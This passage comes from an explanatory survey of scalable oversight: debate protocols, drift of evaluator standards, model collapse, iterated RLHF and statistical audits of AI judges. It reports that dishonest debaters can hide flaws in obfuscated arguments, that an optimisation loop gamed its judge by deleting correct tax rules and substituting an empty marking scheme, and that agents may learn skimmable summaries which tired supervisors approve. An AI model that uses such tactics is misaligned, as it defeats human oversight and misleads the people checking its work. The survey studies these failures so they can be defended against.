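NVIDIA's entry in the 2026 IMO partly followed DeepSeek's approach. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained one of the entry's models on about 415,000 examples, including 52,016 meta-verifications. When they trained another model with reinforcement learning, however, they dropped the reward for accurate self-criticism. During the competition, the search accepted a proof if it received full marks in all 16 separate verdicts, and no further model checked those verdicts.

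The system scored 30 points out of 42, one more than a gold medal required. Its own verifiers and a separate jury of models that graded the proofs afterwards both estimated about 32. The difference came entirely from Problems 3 and 6, for which the official graders gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues describe this as a shared blind spot. Two points are a small error overall, but the error was on the only two problems the system hadn't solved, where an accurate verifier would have been most useful.

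### Benchmarks without an answer key

A critique can be useful even when the critic couldn't have done the work. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), critiques from a weak model improved stronger models' results on reasoning and alignment benchmarks. The weak model only had to suggest a helpful revision without misleading the stronger one. The gains depended heavily on the quality of the critiques, so the training method built on this finding filters out poor ones first.

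Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, used critiques to compare models when nobody has the answers. They asked eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to each write one question and answer in each of 44 areas of mathematics. The other models could object to either, and a question was dropped if an objection held up. Every other model then answered the 352 questions written, and the model that wrote each question either accepted an answer or named a specific error in it. After a short debate, the uninvolved models voted on the objection, and people settled any vote that wasn't unanimous. These people had advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science and spent about 90 hours on the work.

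An answer counts as correct if no critic has successfully objected to it. A confirmed error proves an answer wrong, but an answer with no confirmed errors may still contain some that these critics missed. The definition also depends on errors that someone can check from a short excerpt, such as a counterexample or a failed calculation, and these are rare in essays and policy advice.

In mathematics, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with scores on three established competitions. It barely changed when Marro and colleagues replaced the human adjudicators with a single model, even GPT-3.5. With GPT-5.4 used as ground truth, GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of questions correctly, but its critiques agreed with GPT-5.4 about 95% of the time.

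This is the best recent evidence that a weak evaluator can judge an objection to work it couldn't produce. The 95% figure may make the evidence look stronger than it is, because models mostly criticised answers to their own questions. If GPT-3.5 wrote easy questions, stronger models would usually have answered them correctly, and a critic that accepted every answer would have done well. The human adjudicators could also consult language models, which may have brought their verdicts closer to the models'.

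Marro and colleagues looked for undetected errors by comparing surviving answers to the same question. Of 3,779 pairs, 160 contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. Contradictions appeared in 14% to 18% of pairs involving GPT-3.5 and in almost none between frontier models. Frontier models may make fewer errors, or they may make the same errors as each other.

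### Obfuscated arguments

All of these methods need a critic who can say where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges, and one debater had to defend a wrong answer. That debater could often build an obfuscated argument, with a flaw that neither side could find.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody has found. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors, then splits this into two claims, that it has none below some number *X* and that it has none above *X*. An honest opponent can run a quick test showing that factors exist, so one of the two claims must be false, but the opponent would have to start factoring the number to say which. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting the claims, almost every part the judge examines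 will be true.

The human debaters used a more general method. They chose a subclaim that would probably be true if their answer were right, and had about a 50% chance of being true if their answer were wrong. They then defended that subclaim the same way, by choosing another. After many repetitions, they were either defending something true or had collected enough false assumptions to support nearly anything.

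Adding levels of criticism doesn't solve this. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is false. An honest critic who can't find it can only report that something is wrong and that each step has a 0.1% chance of being false. A judge at the next level will reasonably call that critique unsupported. In the formula at the start of this section, a fatal flaw *y* exists, but no critic can find it.

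The judge can't reject all long arguments, because an honest one may look the same as an obfuscated one. One honest argument in the experiments had around 30 claims, and less than half of it was written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of individual claims to reach the right verdict. A dishonest opponent can object that such an argument must contain a mistake somewhere, and an honest critic makes the same objection to an obfuscated argument. Writing out every step for checking isn't always possible either. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the form of an argument that people can judge may be too long for an AI to produce, even if the AI's own reasoning is short.

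Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument if it is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to survive unless it contains many flaws. They thought many important decisions fit neither description. Experts often know things from long experience that they can't break into steps a layperson could check, and the same may be true of models.

### Prover–estimator debate

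The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* changes what the critic has to do. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true instead of having to name the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach something a person can judge directly.

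Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, knowing that one is false but not which. Bob gives each of them a 90% chance of being true. If the next judgement is final and Alice bets that Bob is too low, she wins 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average she gets

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

She gains nothing from an obfuscated argument, even though Bob never finds the flaw. If all ten subclaims were true, she would win 0.1 every time.

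That small margin is also the protocol's main limitation. A dishonest Bob can cast doubt on a true conclusion by lowering each of ten probabilities slightly, with little penalty. The protocol raises the stakes in later rounds so that an honest Alice can win back her earlier losses, but this works only if her argument is *stable*. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε, for some small ρ. For a conclusion that needs all ten subclaims, ρ is 10. In Li and colleagues' example, where 66 of 99 papers agree, ρ is about 4.

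The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of levels. Three levels would require about 64 debates for the papers and 1,000 for the ten-step argument. For the ten-step argument, choosing branches at random would require no more.

An unstable argument loses whether or not it is true. The protocol therefore protects people from obfuscated arguments, but it doesn't solve the difficulty Barnes and Christiano described, which was distinguishing those arguments from honest ones that are equally unstable. However, its safety doesn't depend on stability, because Bob can still defeat a dishonest Alice on average when her argument is unstable.

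The theorems rely on other assumptions too. An honest Alice must know the right answer to every subclaim she might raise. Bob must be able to use the same abilities as Alice, and the limit on his extra computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims, which is about a billion when *q* is 10. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists but constructs him using the correct answers, so developers would have to find him through training. An early version of the main theorem had an error in its definition of stability, which three of the paper's authors later found and corrected.

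Prover-estimator debate is a poor fit for mathematics because a single false step can invalidate a proof. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could provide computer-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and use the protocol for conclusions that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. However, most of the encouraging results on judging critiques come from mathematics. Experiments are also still needed to test whether language models would learn to behave as the theorems predict.

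## Whether standards drift from one generation to the next

Measuring an error rate requires a fixed standard for the right verdict, but in a chain of evaluators that standard can change too. *Drift of standards* is an unplanned change over generations in what evaluators count as good.

In the novel-writing chain, the people grading A3 made an error because they never saw that the novel's subplots went nowhere. They would have marked it down if they had. Suppose instead that, after years of reading assistants' reports, graders no longer mind loose subplots. Consistency checks would miss this change, because the graders' verdicts agree with one another, with the assistants' reports and with their own verdicts from the month before. Only a comparison with the original graders' verdicts would reveal it.

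Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, distinguish drift from the distortion caused by a fixed but biased evaluator. A judge that has always favoured long answers is biased but hasn't drifted. Developers can measure a constant bias once and correct for it, but they have to keep checking for drift.

### What a chain of learners converges to

The clearest result on drift comes from research on how languages change. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) studies *iterated learning*, in which each learner learns a language from the previous learner's examples, then produces examples for the next. Each Bayesian learner starts with a *prior*, which gives the probability of every hypothesis before any evidence, and uses the examples to update it to a *posterior*. The learner then picks a hypothesis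 at random, choosing each with probability equal to its posterior.

Griffiths and Kalish proved that the chance of a learner holding a given hypothesis converges to the prior, whatever the first teacher believed. The central step is short. Suppose the chance that one learner holds hypothesis *h* already equals the prior P(*h*). Then the examples *d* it produces have overall probability P(*d*), and the chance that the next learner picks *h* is

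Σ P(*h*|*d*) P(*d*) = P(*h*)

where the sum runs over all possible examples. So once the chain has reached the prior, it stays there. Any other starting point moves towards the prior, as long as learners can get from any hypothesis to any other. The first teacher's knowledge enters the chain only once, while the prior has an influence at every step.

Griffiths and Kalish illustrate this with two languages, and the same arithmetic applies to two standards. Suppose a strict evaluator fails novels with loose subplots, a lenient one passes them, and the two agree on half of all novels. Each learner sees one verdict from its predecessor, which errs 5% of the time, and assigns the lenient standard a prior probability of 60%.

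If the predecessor is strict, the next learner is lenient with probability 36%. If the predecessor is lenient, the next is strict with probability 24%. The chance that a learner is lenient then develops as follows:

| Learners after the first teacher | First teacher strict | First teacher lenient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 76% |
| 2 | 50% | 66% |
| 3 | 56% | 63% |
| 5 | 59% | 60% |

When each teacher passes on one verdict, the first teacher's standard has almost no influence after five steps. With ten verdicts, the chance that a strict teacher's pupil is lenient falls below 1%. The chain still ends at 60%, but it takes about 44 generations to get halfway there.

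The prior here includes everything that makes a hypothesis easy to adopt, such as earlier experience and limits on memory. For a language model, it would include pre-training. If the analogy holds, a series of assistants built on the same pre-trained model would move towards whichever standard is easiest for that model to learn.

The result changes if learners always adopt the most probable hypothesis. In the example, a learner would be strict only after seeing a verdict that favoured strictness, and the long-run chance of leniency would be 95%. Any prior between 50% and 95% would give the same figure, so a slight initial preference could become almost universal. It is not settled which case fits language models. Griffiths and Kalish note that the usual way of training neural networks can be seen as picking the most probable hypothesis, and *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025)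 proposes a way to tell whether a given model samples or chooses deterministically. Real learners may also have different priors, and those with the strongest biases can then shift the whole chain towards their view.

### Fresh evidence at every step

The chain forgets its first teacher because nothing new comes in from outside. Suppose that each learner also sees verdicts from a strict human, who slips 5% of the time as well, and that the learner gives these the same weight as its predecessor's. The long-run results are then very different:

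| What each learner sees | Long-run chance of leniency |
|---|---|
| One verdict from its predecessor | 60% |
| Ten verdicts from its predecessor | 60% |
| One from its predecessor and one from the human | 34% |
| One from its predecessor and ten from the human | Under 1% |

If the human's own standard doesn't change, ten new human verdicts per generation prevent drift indefinitely, while ten inherited verdicts only delay it.

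How much each learner can pass on also matters. In *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025), every learner makes one fresh observation and receives a limited message from the previous learner. Accuracy after 20 generations depended non-linearly on how much the message could carry. If learners could pass on all their evidence rather than just a sample of their verdicts, the observations would accumulate and later learners would become more accurate.

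### Model collapse

*Model collapse* is the gradual decline of language models that train on their own output. Rare words and constructions disappear, and the text becomes more uniform. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, explain it as a case of iterated learning. They tested two open models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They had the model generate 50,000 passages, trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, and repeated this for ten generations. Each generation started from a fresh copy, so only the text carried changes forward.

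Guo and colleagues measured compositionality, the degree to which sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. It rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. To check whether the early rise came only from removing noise in messy text, they also started from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar. The score again rose, from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33. Anyone who had stopped checking after three generations would have concluded that self-training was improving the models.

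Keeping the best 70% of the passages in each generation prevented the decline, but discarding a random 30% didn't. A larger model picked the best passages by testing whether a reader could answer questions from a passage, whether its claims were consistent, and whether its meaning survived summarising. This model stayed the same throughout, so it provided a fixed outside reference. The experiment concerned the structure of text, though, and a standard for judging work might not change in the same way.

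Model collapse is also much milder if developers keep the original human data and add each generation's output to it. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each generation estimates an average from a sample of fixed size, and the next sample comes from that estimate. Let the first estimate have variance *v*. If each new sample replaces the old one, every generation adds another *v*, so the variance after ten generations is 10*v*. If each generation pools all the samples so far, the *k*-th sample has only 1/*k* of the weight, and the total is

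*v* (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100) ≈ 1.55*v*

This never exceeds 1.65*v*, however long the chain is. The calculation covers only random error. In recursive evaluation, the old human verdicts are also about old kinds of work. Verdicts on chapter summaries would help preserve the standard for summaries, but they provide little information about what makes a whole novel good.

### Repeated rounds of human feedback

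AI companies commonly repeat reward modelling over several rounds, each time collecting new preferences on the latest model's answers. Reward modelling for language models is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether this repetition prevents overoptimisation, which occurred in the Atari experiment when scores rose while real performance collapsed.

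One experiment used small models over four rounds. In each round, the language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a much larger "gold" model, standing in for human raters, chose the better answer in each pair. The smaller reward model learned from these choices. Over the rounds, its scores moved closer to the gold model's. Heavy training pushed the gold score below zero in the first round, but by the fourth the score stayed positive. Most methods gained little after the third round, and all of them still showed some overoptimisation.

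Two design choices mattered most. Training the reward model on the preferences from every round worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. Restarting the language model from its original version in each round was safest. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's model, it overoptimised in the second round and didn't recover, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. A bad model can therefore damage the models trained from it, even when the feedback is good.

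The results are encouraging for repeatedly using fresh feedback. But one unchanging gold model gave every label, so the standard couldn't drift. Human raters might apply a different standard after four rounds of reading a model's answers.

In *self-rewarding* training, introduced in 2024, a model scores its own answers and trains on the results, so the rater changes with the model instead of staying fixed. *Meta-rewarding* training adds another level, in which the model also judges its own judgements and learns from the results. Gong and colleagues warn that if developers revise an evaluator using outputs it selected earlier, each round may reinforce its blind spots.

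### A loop that deleted correct rules

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes how a standard changed in commercial use. Wahi ran loops in which one model rewrites another's instructions, an AI judge scores the results, and the loop keeps the instructions that score best. Some of these loops improved agents that check contracts for legal compliance.

Human reviewers had judged the contract clauses, but the program that imported their decisions looked for a particular piece of text in each record. If the text was missing, the program recorded the clause as compliant, even where the reviewer's comment described a violation. An agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses therefore received a "compliant" label. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and counted the report as a false alarm. The optimiser then removed the tax rules from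 the agent's instructions.

A software bug changed the standard, and the loop then adjusted the agent to fit it. The judge wasn't mistaken about tax law, and nobody had decided that missing tax clauses were acceptable. The bug would have caused one wrong score in a one-off evaluation, but in the loop it made the agent worse while raising its score.

In an early prototype of another loop, the optimiser rewrote the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. One revision replaced the marking scheme with a placeholder. The scoring program could no longer read the judge's replies and silently recorded a 3 for everything. Since human ratings were closer to 3 on average than the judge's had been, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the loop selected the empty marking scheme. A person discovered this during an audit.

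A model produced part of the human standard for that code. Senior engineers had scored 15 collections of code. Wahi then tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 points of theirs on average, and used it to label the other 39. Wahi acknowledges that this puts a model in the position the paper warns against. Any bias in the labelling model becomes part of the standard for later judges, and someone who saw only the finished dataset could think humans had scored all 54 collections.

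This is one practitioner's account, with test sets of 9 to 100 cases and mostly single runs, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often. Wahi's remedy is to let simple automatic checks overrule the AI judge. In about fifty rounds of optimisation, these checks rejected or reversed 13 changes, including one that had cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. They might not have saved the tax rules, because a held-out test set doesn't help if its labels came through the same faulty program.

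### When the raters change

People's standards also shift while they work. Someone grading fifty summaries may notice a kind of flaw in the twentieth that they hadn't thought to look for, and deduct marks for it from then on. Evaluation researchers call this *criteria drift*. It can be an improvement, since people often learn what they want from a piece of work only by seeing examples. A chain that froze its first marking scheme would lose what its raters learned afterward.

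Developers can distinguish learning from drift by having raters regrade a set of old items without seeing their earlier verdicts. If the verdicts have changed, the raters can compare both sets of verdicts and decide which standard they want. If they choose the new one, the change is deliberate, and the developers can relabel older data to match.

Fatigue can change supervisors' standards even when they have learned nothing new. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop among people who supervise AI agents. A supervisor who must approve one action after another gets tired and starts to accept any explanation that reads well. If developers treat those approvals as signs of success and train on them, the next agent learns to write confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make careful checking even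 harder, so the supervisor approves more.

Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier research that supports parts of this loop. People who rely on automation for long periods tend to lose the skills they need to supervise it, and users often prefer flattering models. But their paper is a position paper and describes the whole loop only as a potential one. Nobody seems to have studied it over several rounds of training.

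Mitchell and colleagues suggest ways to detect whether human supervisors have stopped paying attention. Supervisors who spend steadily less time on each review while approving just as often may have done so. A fall in disagreements with the agent is harder to interpret, because the agent may have improved. Planting known errors in its output can show which has happened, since an attentive supervisor should still catch them. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that preference training can be part of oversight only if developers check approvals against an independent measure of how carefully people are reviewing.

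### Alignment as a stock that decays

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result falls much less because it depends on human time. The gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. In the model, this gap puts growing pressure on alignment, which people must keep maintaining. With any fixed amount of oversight, they can sustain alignment only up to a "maintenance frontier", beyond which it decays unless they become better at steering the agents.

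A much simpler calculation gives the flavour of the idea. Suppose alignment is a stock that loses a fraction δ of its value each year, while oversight adds a fixed amount *m*. The stock settles at

*m*/δ

If oversight adds 5 points a year and 5% of the stock decays each year, the stock settles at 100. If the decay rate doubles while oversight stays the same, the stock falls to 50 without anyone making a mistake.

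Catalini and colleagues expect human oversight to become scarcer. Junior staff become experts partly by doing routine work, so automating that work reduces the supply of future experts. Current experts also have an incentive to turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them.

These consequences follow from the model's assumptions, the most important of which are that verification remains tied to scarce human time and that a wider gap causes alignment to decay. Catalini and colleagues give reasons to find both plausible, but a model of this kind can't measure whether the alignment of real AI systems decays, or how fast. If people could check an AI's work by judging a few short critiques, the first assumption would fail.

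Christiano assumes the opposite in describing a basin of attraction, where small errors tend to correct themselves. Griffiths and Kalish's theorem suggests how both assumptions could be right in different cases. A chain of learners moves towards what they are already disposed to believe. If that is close to what people want, the chain would behave like Christiano's basin. Otherwise, alignment would decay without steady correction from outside.

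### A fixed reference for each new evaluator

Developers sometimes have good reason to replace an evaluator, for example because models have learned to exploit it. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that replaces evaluators while limiting drift. The system searches for better AI agents by repeatedly editing their code, and it improves the agents that do a task together with the evaluators that judge them.

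The search runs in stretches called epochs:

1. During an epoch, one evaluator stays frozen and judges all the work, so every agent faces the same standard.
2. Meanwhile, the system develops rival evaluators and tests them on an *anchor*, a fixed set of examples with objective or human labels.
3. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it has a higher score on the anchor. Ties go to the current one.
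4. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator.

Let *Q* be an evaluator's true score on the anchor. If the system's estimates of these scores are off by at most η, then

*Q*(new) ≥ *Q*(old) − 2η

With estimates accurate to 2 percentage points, each replacement can lower the true score by at most 4 points, so ten unlucky replacements could in principle lower it by 40. If the system tests every candidate on the whole anchor, η is zero and the score can only rise.

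The fourth step deletes scores that come from a standard the system has abandoned. This is consistent with Wolf and colleagues' finding that it is best to keep all the old data, because their labels all came from one standard. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores, the ranking of agents barely changed after the evaluator was replaced, so the new evaluator had little influence.

The method improved results on several tasks. On programming problems with objective tests, a search with an evolving code reviewer solved 82.1%, compared with 75.0% for a search whose evaluation stayed fixed. In paper reviewing, a reviewer from the fixed search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues corrected this by collecting the AI-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted and rewarding its successors for rejecting them. The new reviewer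 accepted AI and human papers at similar rates and agreed with the human decisions 80% of the time.

This correction also made the standard stricter. The new reviewer accepted 32% of a set of human-written papers, while the original human reviewers had accepted half. It earned credit for rejecting any AI-written paper in the collection, even a good one. Iacob and colleagues chose the stricter standard deliberately, so it isn't drift, but the anchor alone no longer determined the standard. This weakens their guarantee, because the collection of papers changes with each replacement.

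They acknowledge that the anchor limits the method. A weak, noisy or biased anchor lets evaluators drift, and even a good one ties them to its judgements, including the mistaken ones. Their anchors were past decisions on scientific papers, human grades for olympiad proofs, and code changes that had been accepted or rejected. No human experts scored the papers and proofs that the system produced.

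A fixed anchor can also stop representing the work that an evaluator has to judge. An evaluator might still score perfectly on old human papers while its standard for new AI-written ones drifts. If developers repeatedly select evaluators on the same small set, the chosen evaluators may fit only that set. Wahi saw this when tuning a judge on 15 collections of code. The judge matched the reference scores 80% of the time on those 15, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. Adding expert verdicts on recent work would keep an anchor relevant, provided the experts still apply the standard people want to preserve.

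## What direct expert audits can and cannot anchor

Fresh expert verdicts can keep a chain of evaluators from drifting, but experts have time to check only a tiny share of what the chain produces. In an *audit*, developers draw a random sample of the chain's judgements or subtasks, and trusted experts judge the sample without AI help. Developers use the results to put an upper bound on the error rate in everything the experts didn't check, or to correct for it.

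In the novel-writing chain, auditors might sample 300 of A1's chapter summaries, read the corresponding chapters, and note which summaries leave out something important. They would need to do this before seeing any assistant's opinion, because an assistant that tends to miss subplots, as A1 does, could lead them to miss subplots too.

### What a clean sample proves

If a share *p* of all judgements is wrong, the chance that *n* random checks find no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

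*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If experts check 300 judgements and find no errors, that supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that under 1% of all the judgements are wrong. If the true rate were 1% or more, a sample of that size would contain no errors less than one time in twenty. A sample of 300 works almost as well for ten million judgements as for ten thousand. One error among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%.

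The bound also depends on the share of errors that experts catch, which developers can estimate by planting known errors in the sample. If experts catch only half, 300 checks that find no errors support an error rate under 2%, rather than under 1%.

### From subtasks to a whole evaluation

If an evaluation has *N* subtasks, the chance that it contains at least one mistake is at most

*N* × *p*

The chance that a tree contains a mistake is at most the number of steps times *p*, the error rate per step, whether or not the mistakes are independent. Aksu's example of a recursive task had 121 steps, so an upper limit of 1% on *p* gives a useless bound of 121%. If the mistakes were independent, up to 70% of such trees could contain one. To show that at most 5% do, auditors would have to show that *p* is below about 0.04%, which takes about 7,300 checks that find no mistakes.

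Checking complete trees takes the same effort. To support the claim that fewer than 5% of trees contain an error, experts would have to check sixty trees, which contain 7,260 steps, and find no errors. If they could judge the final answers directly, they would need only sixty checks, but recursive evaluation exists because they often can't.

The bound on wrong verdicts is lower if most subtask errors are harmless. If only one in twenty changes the final verdict, the 1% bound per step implies a bound of about 6% on wrong verdicts. Developers would have to measure that one-in-twenty figure too, for example by inserting errors and seeing how often the verdict changes.

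Auditors should also sample each level separately, because a random sample of all steps will include few from the top. In the 121-step tree, 81 steps are at the bottom and only one is at the top. Suppose the top step is wrong in 10% of evaluations and every other step is always right. A random sample of 300 steps from many evaluations would include only two or three top steps on average, and it would contain no errors 78% of the time, even though one verdict in ten was wrong.

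Debate can still run into the problem of large trees even though the judge settles only one small claim, because the debaters choose that claim. If a judge would get 1% of a thousand possible claims wrong, a dishonest debater has about ten to steer towards. Auditing a random sample measures the judge's accuracy on typical claims, not on the ones a dishonest debater would look for.

### Correcting a judge with known error rates

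When an AI judge is clearly imperfect, an audit can still be useful for correcting its results. Suppose a judge passes 76% of a model's answers. Experts check a sample and find that the judge accepts 90% of correct answers (its true-positive rate) and 20% of wrong ones (its false-positive rate). If the true share of correct answers is θ, the judge should pass

0.9θ + 0.2(1 − θ)

of them. Setting this equal to 0.76 gives

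θ = (0.76 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.80

So 80% of the answers are correct. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. It corrects the total without showing which verdicts are wrong, so it can help developers decide whether to trust a model but can't fix the individual labels used to train the next model.

The correction also goes out of date when training makes a judge easier to fool, as it did in Zhou's self-play experiment. Suppose training raises the false-positive rate in the example above from 20% to 40% without improving the model. The judge now passes 80% of the answers. Developers who still use the old rates will calculate a true accuracy of 86% and report a 6-point gain that never happened. To avoid this error, they need new expert labels for every generation.

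*Prediction-powered inference* uses the same two ingredients, a small set of expert labels and a large set of AI verdicts, without estimating the judge's two error rates separately. It starts with the judge's pass rate on the large set and adds the average difference between expert and judge on the audited sample:

estimate = judge's pass rate + average of (expert's score − judge's score)

If the judge passes 76% of 10,000 answers, and the experts pass 4 percentage points more than the judge on the audited sample, the estimated pass rate is 80%. This estimate is right on average, however biased the judge is, provided the audited sample is random and the experts are right. A bad judge can make it noisier than an estimate from the expert labels alone, so a refined version of the method gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they correlate weakly with the experts'.

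The methods differ a lot in how much they get out of the same labels. The table shows the typical error (one standard error) for the judge in the example, with 100 expert labels and 10,000 AI verdicts:

| Method | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 4.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction, error rates estimated from the 100 labels | 4.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.5 |
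| Prediction-powered inference with the best weighting | 3.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction, error rates known exactly | 0.6 |

Even with ten thousand verdicts from a fairly good judge, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is slightly less accurate than an estimate from the 100 labelled answers alone. Only about 20 of those answers are wrong, so they give only a rough estimate of the judge's false-positive rate, and the correction carries that error into the final result.

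Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, call the distance between estimated and exactly known error rates the "Oracle Gap". Their test certifies that a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. It converts the limit into the rate at which the judge should flag failures, then subtracts a margin for uncertainty about the judge. For the judge above, which flags 80% of failures and 10% of good answers, a limit of 25% failures corresponds to 27.5% flagged. With 100 expert labels, the margin is about 5 points, so the model passes only if the judge flags fewer than about 22% of its answers, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 17%. A test on the 100 expert labels alone would have certified the model at about 18%, so this judge isn't accurate enough to help. Feng and colleagues also worked out which judges are accurate enough. They acknowledge that prediction-powered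 methods usually get more from the same data, but defend their method as a way to show developers what is wrong with a judge.

The estimated rates do so badly partly because a small sample can produce implausible values. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, while keeping the error rates within ranges that the expert labels support. This adds a little bias but reduces noise. The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that treats the judge's confident and unconfident verdicts separately reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when expert labels were scarcest, but they are too small to reduce the number of labels an audit needs tenfold.

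### The limit on saving expert labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) explain why none of these methods does much better. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, they proved that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, its verdicts can at best halve the number of expert labels needed. This limit applies to any method that gives the right answer on average, however many AI verdicts it uses.

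The proof depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the truth. The most that the judge's verdicts can multiply the value of each expert label is

1 / (1 − ρ²)

If the judge is right no more often than the model, ρ² is at most one half, so the factor is at most 2. In the example, the judge is right 88% of the time and the model 80%, but ρ² is only 0.43, so 100 expert labels are worth about 175. If the model improves to 95% and the judge's error rates stay the same, the 100 labels are worth only 125. Each AI verdict therefore replaces less expert labeling as the capability gap grows.

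High agreement between the judge and experts doesn't prevent this. If a model is right 95% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer would agree with the experts 95% of the time but provide no information about which answers are wrong.

An uncorrected judge can rank better models lower. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and grades other models against its own answers. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, which the judge marks as mistakes, so it scores 95. Model B gets the same 80 right and 10 more, so it scores 90. Dorner and colleagues showed that this reversal always happens when two-choice classifiers of this kind are strictly better than their judge. In a real test with Llama-3-70B judging ten leading models, the ranking was badly scrambled but not fully reversed.

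In the experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, the factor was often well below 2. With ordinary pass-or-fail verdicts, it exceeded 2 only when leading models judged a much weaker one. The models tested are from 2024 and earlier, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models are involved.

The limit of 2 assumes that judging is about as hard as the task. Dorner and colleagues extended the result to better judges, and the limit rises to 10 if a judge makes only a fifth as many mistakes as the model. The number of experts a chain needs therefore depends partly on whether critiques are easier to judge than the work. The evidence that they are is strongest in mathematics, where AI judges might replace a lot of expert labour. They probably can't do so for long-range forecasts and other fuzzy tasks.

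The theorem also assumes that experts label a random sample. Choosing the items more carefully helps somewhat. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how closely an AI judge's scores follow those of human raters. It draws 20 random subsets, measures how well the judge agrees with several other AI judges on each, and sends people the subset where that agreement is closest to the agreement on the full dataset. Across 15 datasets, this cut the average error by 18.7% and the number of human labels needed by 32.5%.

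The method uses AI judges to predict which samples will be representative for human raters, which is risky when the judges share mistakes. The simple 3/*n* bound also does not apply to a sample picked this way. The method is more useful to developers who need a good estimate of a judge's quality on a small budget than to those who need a guarantee.

### Using the same audit again

Expert labels are expensive, so developers want to use them more than once. Reuse is safe for measuring a fixed system, but it becomes a problem when developers use the results to choose which changes to keep, because later changes then build on whatever happened to score well on those items. The simplest case is the null loop, in which a system appears to improve by selecting lucky scores.

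Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, propose a rule called REUSE that lets developers use one test set repeatedly and still limits the chance of ever accepting a useless change. It needs two conditions:

- Developers draw the test set independently of everything that shapes the search.
- The search learns only which change, if any, the rule accepted. It never sees scores or individual results.

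Under these conditions, the test set can influence later proposals only through the list of past decisions, and the possible lists can be counted. With eight candidates per round, a search that reaches round 100 after accepting three changes could have taken about 80 million paths. REUSE divides its allowed error, say 5% for the entire run, among all the comparisons that could arise on any possible path, so there is at least a 95% probability that every change it accepts is a real improvement.

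REUSE therefore requires stronger evidence as the search goes on. Suppose a candidate and the current system get different results on 10% of a 2,000-item test set. In the first round, REUSE can reliably detect an improvement of about 2.7 percentage points. By round 100, after three accepted changes, the improvement must be about 6 points for REUSE to detect it reliably. With 10,000 items, these figures fall to 1.2 and 2.7 points.

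Sun and colleagues tested the rule on programs that classify types of forest. A small language model suggested changes for 200 rounds, and a separate set of 50,000 examples showed which ones had really helped. These are the results of 30 runs with 2,000 test items:

| Rule | Changes accepted per run | Useless or harmful changes, all runs | True improvement, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
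| Accept the best-scoring candidate | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Elite, a population-based search | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 |
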